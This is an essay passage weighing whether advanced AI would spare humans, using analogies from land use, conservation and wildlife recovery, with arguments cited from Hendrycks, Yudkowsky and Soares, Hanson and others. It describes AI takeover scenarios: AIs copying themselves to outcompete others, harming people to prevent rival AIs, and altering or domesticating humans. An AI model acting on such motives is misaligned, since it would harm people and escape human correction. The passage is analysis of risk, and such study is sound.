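A lone AI would copy itself only if the copies served its goal, so one with a satiable goal might stop. Competition makes stopping harder, because an AI that keeps copying itself can outnumber those that stop. Suppose 99 AIs are content with what they have and make no copies, while one more doubles its numbers every year. After ten years, that one has become 1,024, or 91% of the total. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this kind of selection could leave the most influential AIs with selfish tendencies, though unprecedented global coordination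 could prevent it. So abundance is less likely to last among many AIs than under one that can stop the others from multiplying.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans never had to choose between the land they already had and chimpanzees' forests. An AI could likewise use both space and Earth.

That argument is logically sound, but chimpanzees are weak evidence for it because humanity doesn't own its land as a single agent. A farmer who clears forest in Guinea may have only a few hectares and a family to feed, and can't farm an empty field in Canada instead, so that farmer doesn't have abundance. A rich buyer of tropical timber is a better match for a wealthy AI. Rich countries do shift a good deal of harm to other countries, but much forest clearing serves far poorer people.

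The same division helps explain why widespread affection for chimpanzees has achieved little. Most people who donate to protect them have no say over who clears the forest. A single AI that cared slightly about humans could weigh that concern in every decision. But if it were indifferent, no part of it would campaign for them. The chimpanzees' situation is therefore more like that of people among many AIs, only some of which care about them, than that of people facing one AI.

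### Being conserved by an AI

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that AIs will preserve humans as conservationists preserve nature. They argue that AIs probably won't want to, and that human conservation would be a poor model even if they did. Their objection is that people mainly protect what appeals to them for other reasons. Pandas have many defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Conservation also often loses to other goals, but their objection doesn't depend on this, and better technology might fix it.

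The evidence on income and threatened species partly supports them, since Naidoo and Adamowicz found an improvement at high incomes only for birds. But people have sometimes protected unappealing species at real cost. In 1978 the US Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that few people had heard of. The law covered endangered species whatever they looked like. The protection didn't last, because Congress exempted the dam the following year.

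Selectiveness could even help humans. An AI trained on human writing would have learned more about people than about anything else, so if it came to value a few things, people would be likely candidates, much as people have singled out pandas for protection. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs acquire values this way. They remark in a footnote that an AI that simply absorbed preferences from its reading would care about Hell about as much as Heaven, so it would also need a bias towards what people speak well of. Developers do train language models to favour what people approve of, so some bias of that kind is plausible, though it's unclear whether it would go deep enough.

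*But why would the AI kill us?* acknowledges that many of the horses that remained after tractors took over their work did so because people enjoy having them. Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

Being liked by an AI may not be enough to protect people, since it might still alter them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, for example, a breed of humans without music or loneliness. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they suggest that an AI that valued people for their historical importance might keep only a digital record of them, and that one that wanted fascinating minds could probably design some it found more interesting than ours.

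Conservation usually protects species rather than individual animals. Norway, for example, conserves its wolf population but still shoots some wolves. If an AI cared about humanity in that way, humanity could survive while most people died.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test" that looks directly for the right kind of concern in AIs that deal with weaker agents. An AI would pass if it recognised the ethical risks of domesticating people, such as manipulating their preferences, and avoided them. The proposal is conceptual, and a capable AI might give the right answers without meaning them.

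### How people differ from wild animals

The most important difference in people's favour is probably that they are making the AI. Chimpanzees had no say in what the first humans cared about, but people choose how to train an AI, test the result and can try again, at least until an AI can stop them. This difference also does the most to weaken forecasts based on how humans have treated animals, because it could change the AI's motives.

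People can also speak, and they understand a great deal. Hanson, quoted by Vinding, argues that goldfish fail to understand humans because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas human science can describe many kinds of minds, including much more capable ones. This makes bargaining possible, as it isn't with ants, but people would still need something to offer. Vinding uses chess to suggest that human ability already covers much of the possible range. The highest human rating is 2,882, and estimates put a perfect player at about 3,600. With a gap of that size, the weaker side still wins only about 1.5% of the time, even if it understands why it is losing.

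People own property, which no wild animal does. Hanson thinks nature is doomed but doesn't predict the same for humans. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2016), he imagines them living comfortably on their investments in retirement, far from the cities of copied minds. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* quotes him as saying that the tiny fraction of future humans who aren't robots might well keep a high standard of living, while most of humanity's descendants live near subsistence.

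This is a serious reply to the wage problem. If machines multiply and land and energy become scarce, whoever owns the land and energy gets richer. But people who own nothing except their ability to work would lose their income, and Korinek points out that resources would still have prices even in a very abundant economy. Ownership also protects people only while somebody enforces it. American courts enforce land titles in Kentucky, but it isn't clear who would enforce them against a superintelligence.

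Tipler argues that machines might not want the same places we do. Humans and wild animals compete so much because they like the same warm, fertile, well-watered places. Machines might prefer space, where they would have constant sunlight and no rust. Earth could be to them what Japan's steep mountains are to rice farmers, more trouble than it is worth. This would help humans once the machines were established in space, but they would start on Earth, and a machine can use rock and sunlight in more places than a rice farmer can use steep ground.

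Other differences put people in a worse position than animals. People might build a rival AI, which gives an AI a motive for harm that people seldom have towards animals, since deer can't build a rival to humanity. An AI that runs on electricity also needs neither food nor oxygen, so it lacks one reason people have to preserve the living world. People who destroy soils, forests and clean air eventually harm themselves, and Hanson expects that even a very greedy humanity would preserve some working ecosystems until it could make food without farms.

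### Which findings carry over

The following table sets the main findings about land and animals beside their likely causes.

| What happened | Why it happened | Would it hold for an indifferent AI? |
|---|---|---|
| People found huge new sources of supply and kept using the old ones | The old sources were still worth the effort | Yes, while it wants more and taking is cheap |
| Building and farming destroyed habitat as a side effect | The animals were in the way | Yes, wherever it builds |
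| Forest returned to poor farmland | Labour became expensive | No, if it can copy labour |
| Farmland roughly stopped expanding | Yields rose and population growth slowed | Partly, since better methods could spare land but its numbers might keep growing |
| Meat consumption levelled off in the richest countries | People can eat only so much | Only if its goal is satiable |
| City air became cleaner | Rich people breathe it | No |
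| Bison, wolves and whales recovered | People protected them, usually at low cost | No, unless people can still impose rules on it |

The harm in the animal record carries over to advanced AI more easily than the recoveries do, because harm requires only that something be useful or in the way. Each recovery depended on something particular to humans, such as their wages, their need for clean air, the limits on how much they eat, or their fondness for whales. An AI that cared a little about people might similarly protect them if doing so took few of its resources, but the animal record isn't evidence of how likely an AI is to care.

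Even where a human restraint carries over to advanced AI, it may come too late. The whaling moratorium began 55 years after the huge blue whale catch of 1930–31. That interval gave scientists time to notice the decline and campaigners time to change the law. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than 10¹⁶-fold in 55 years.
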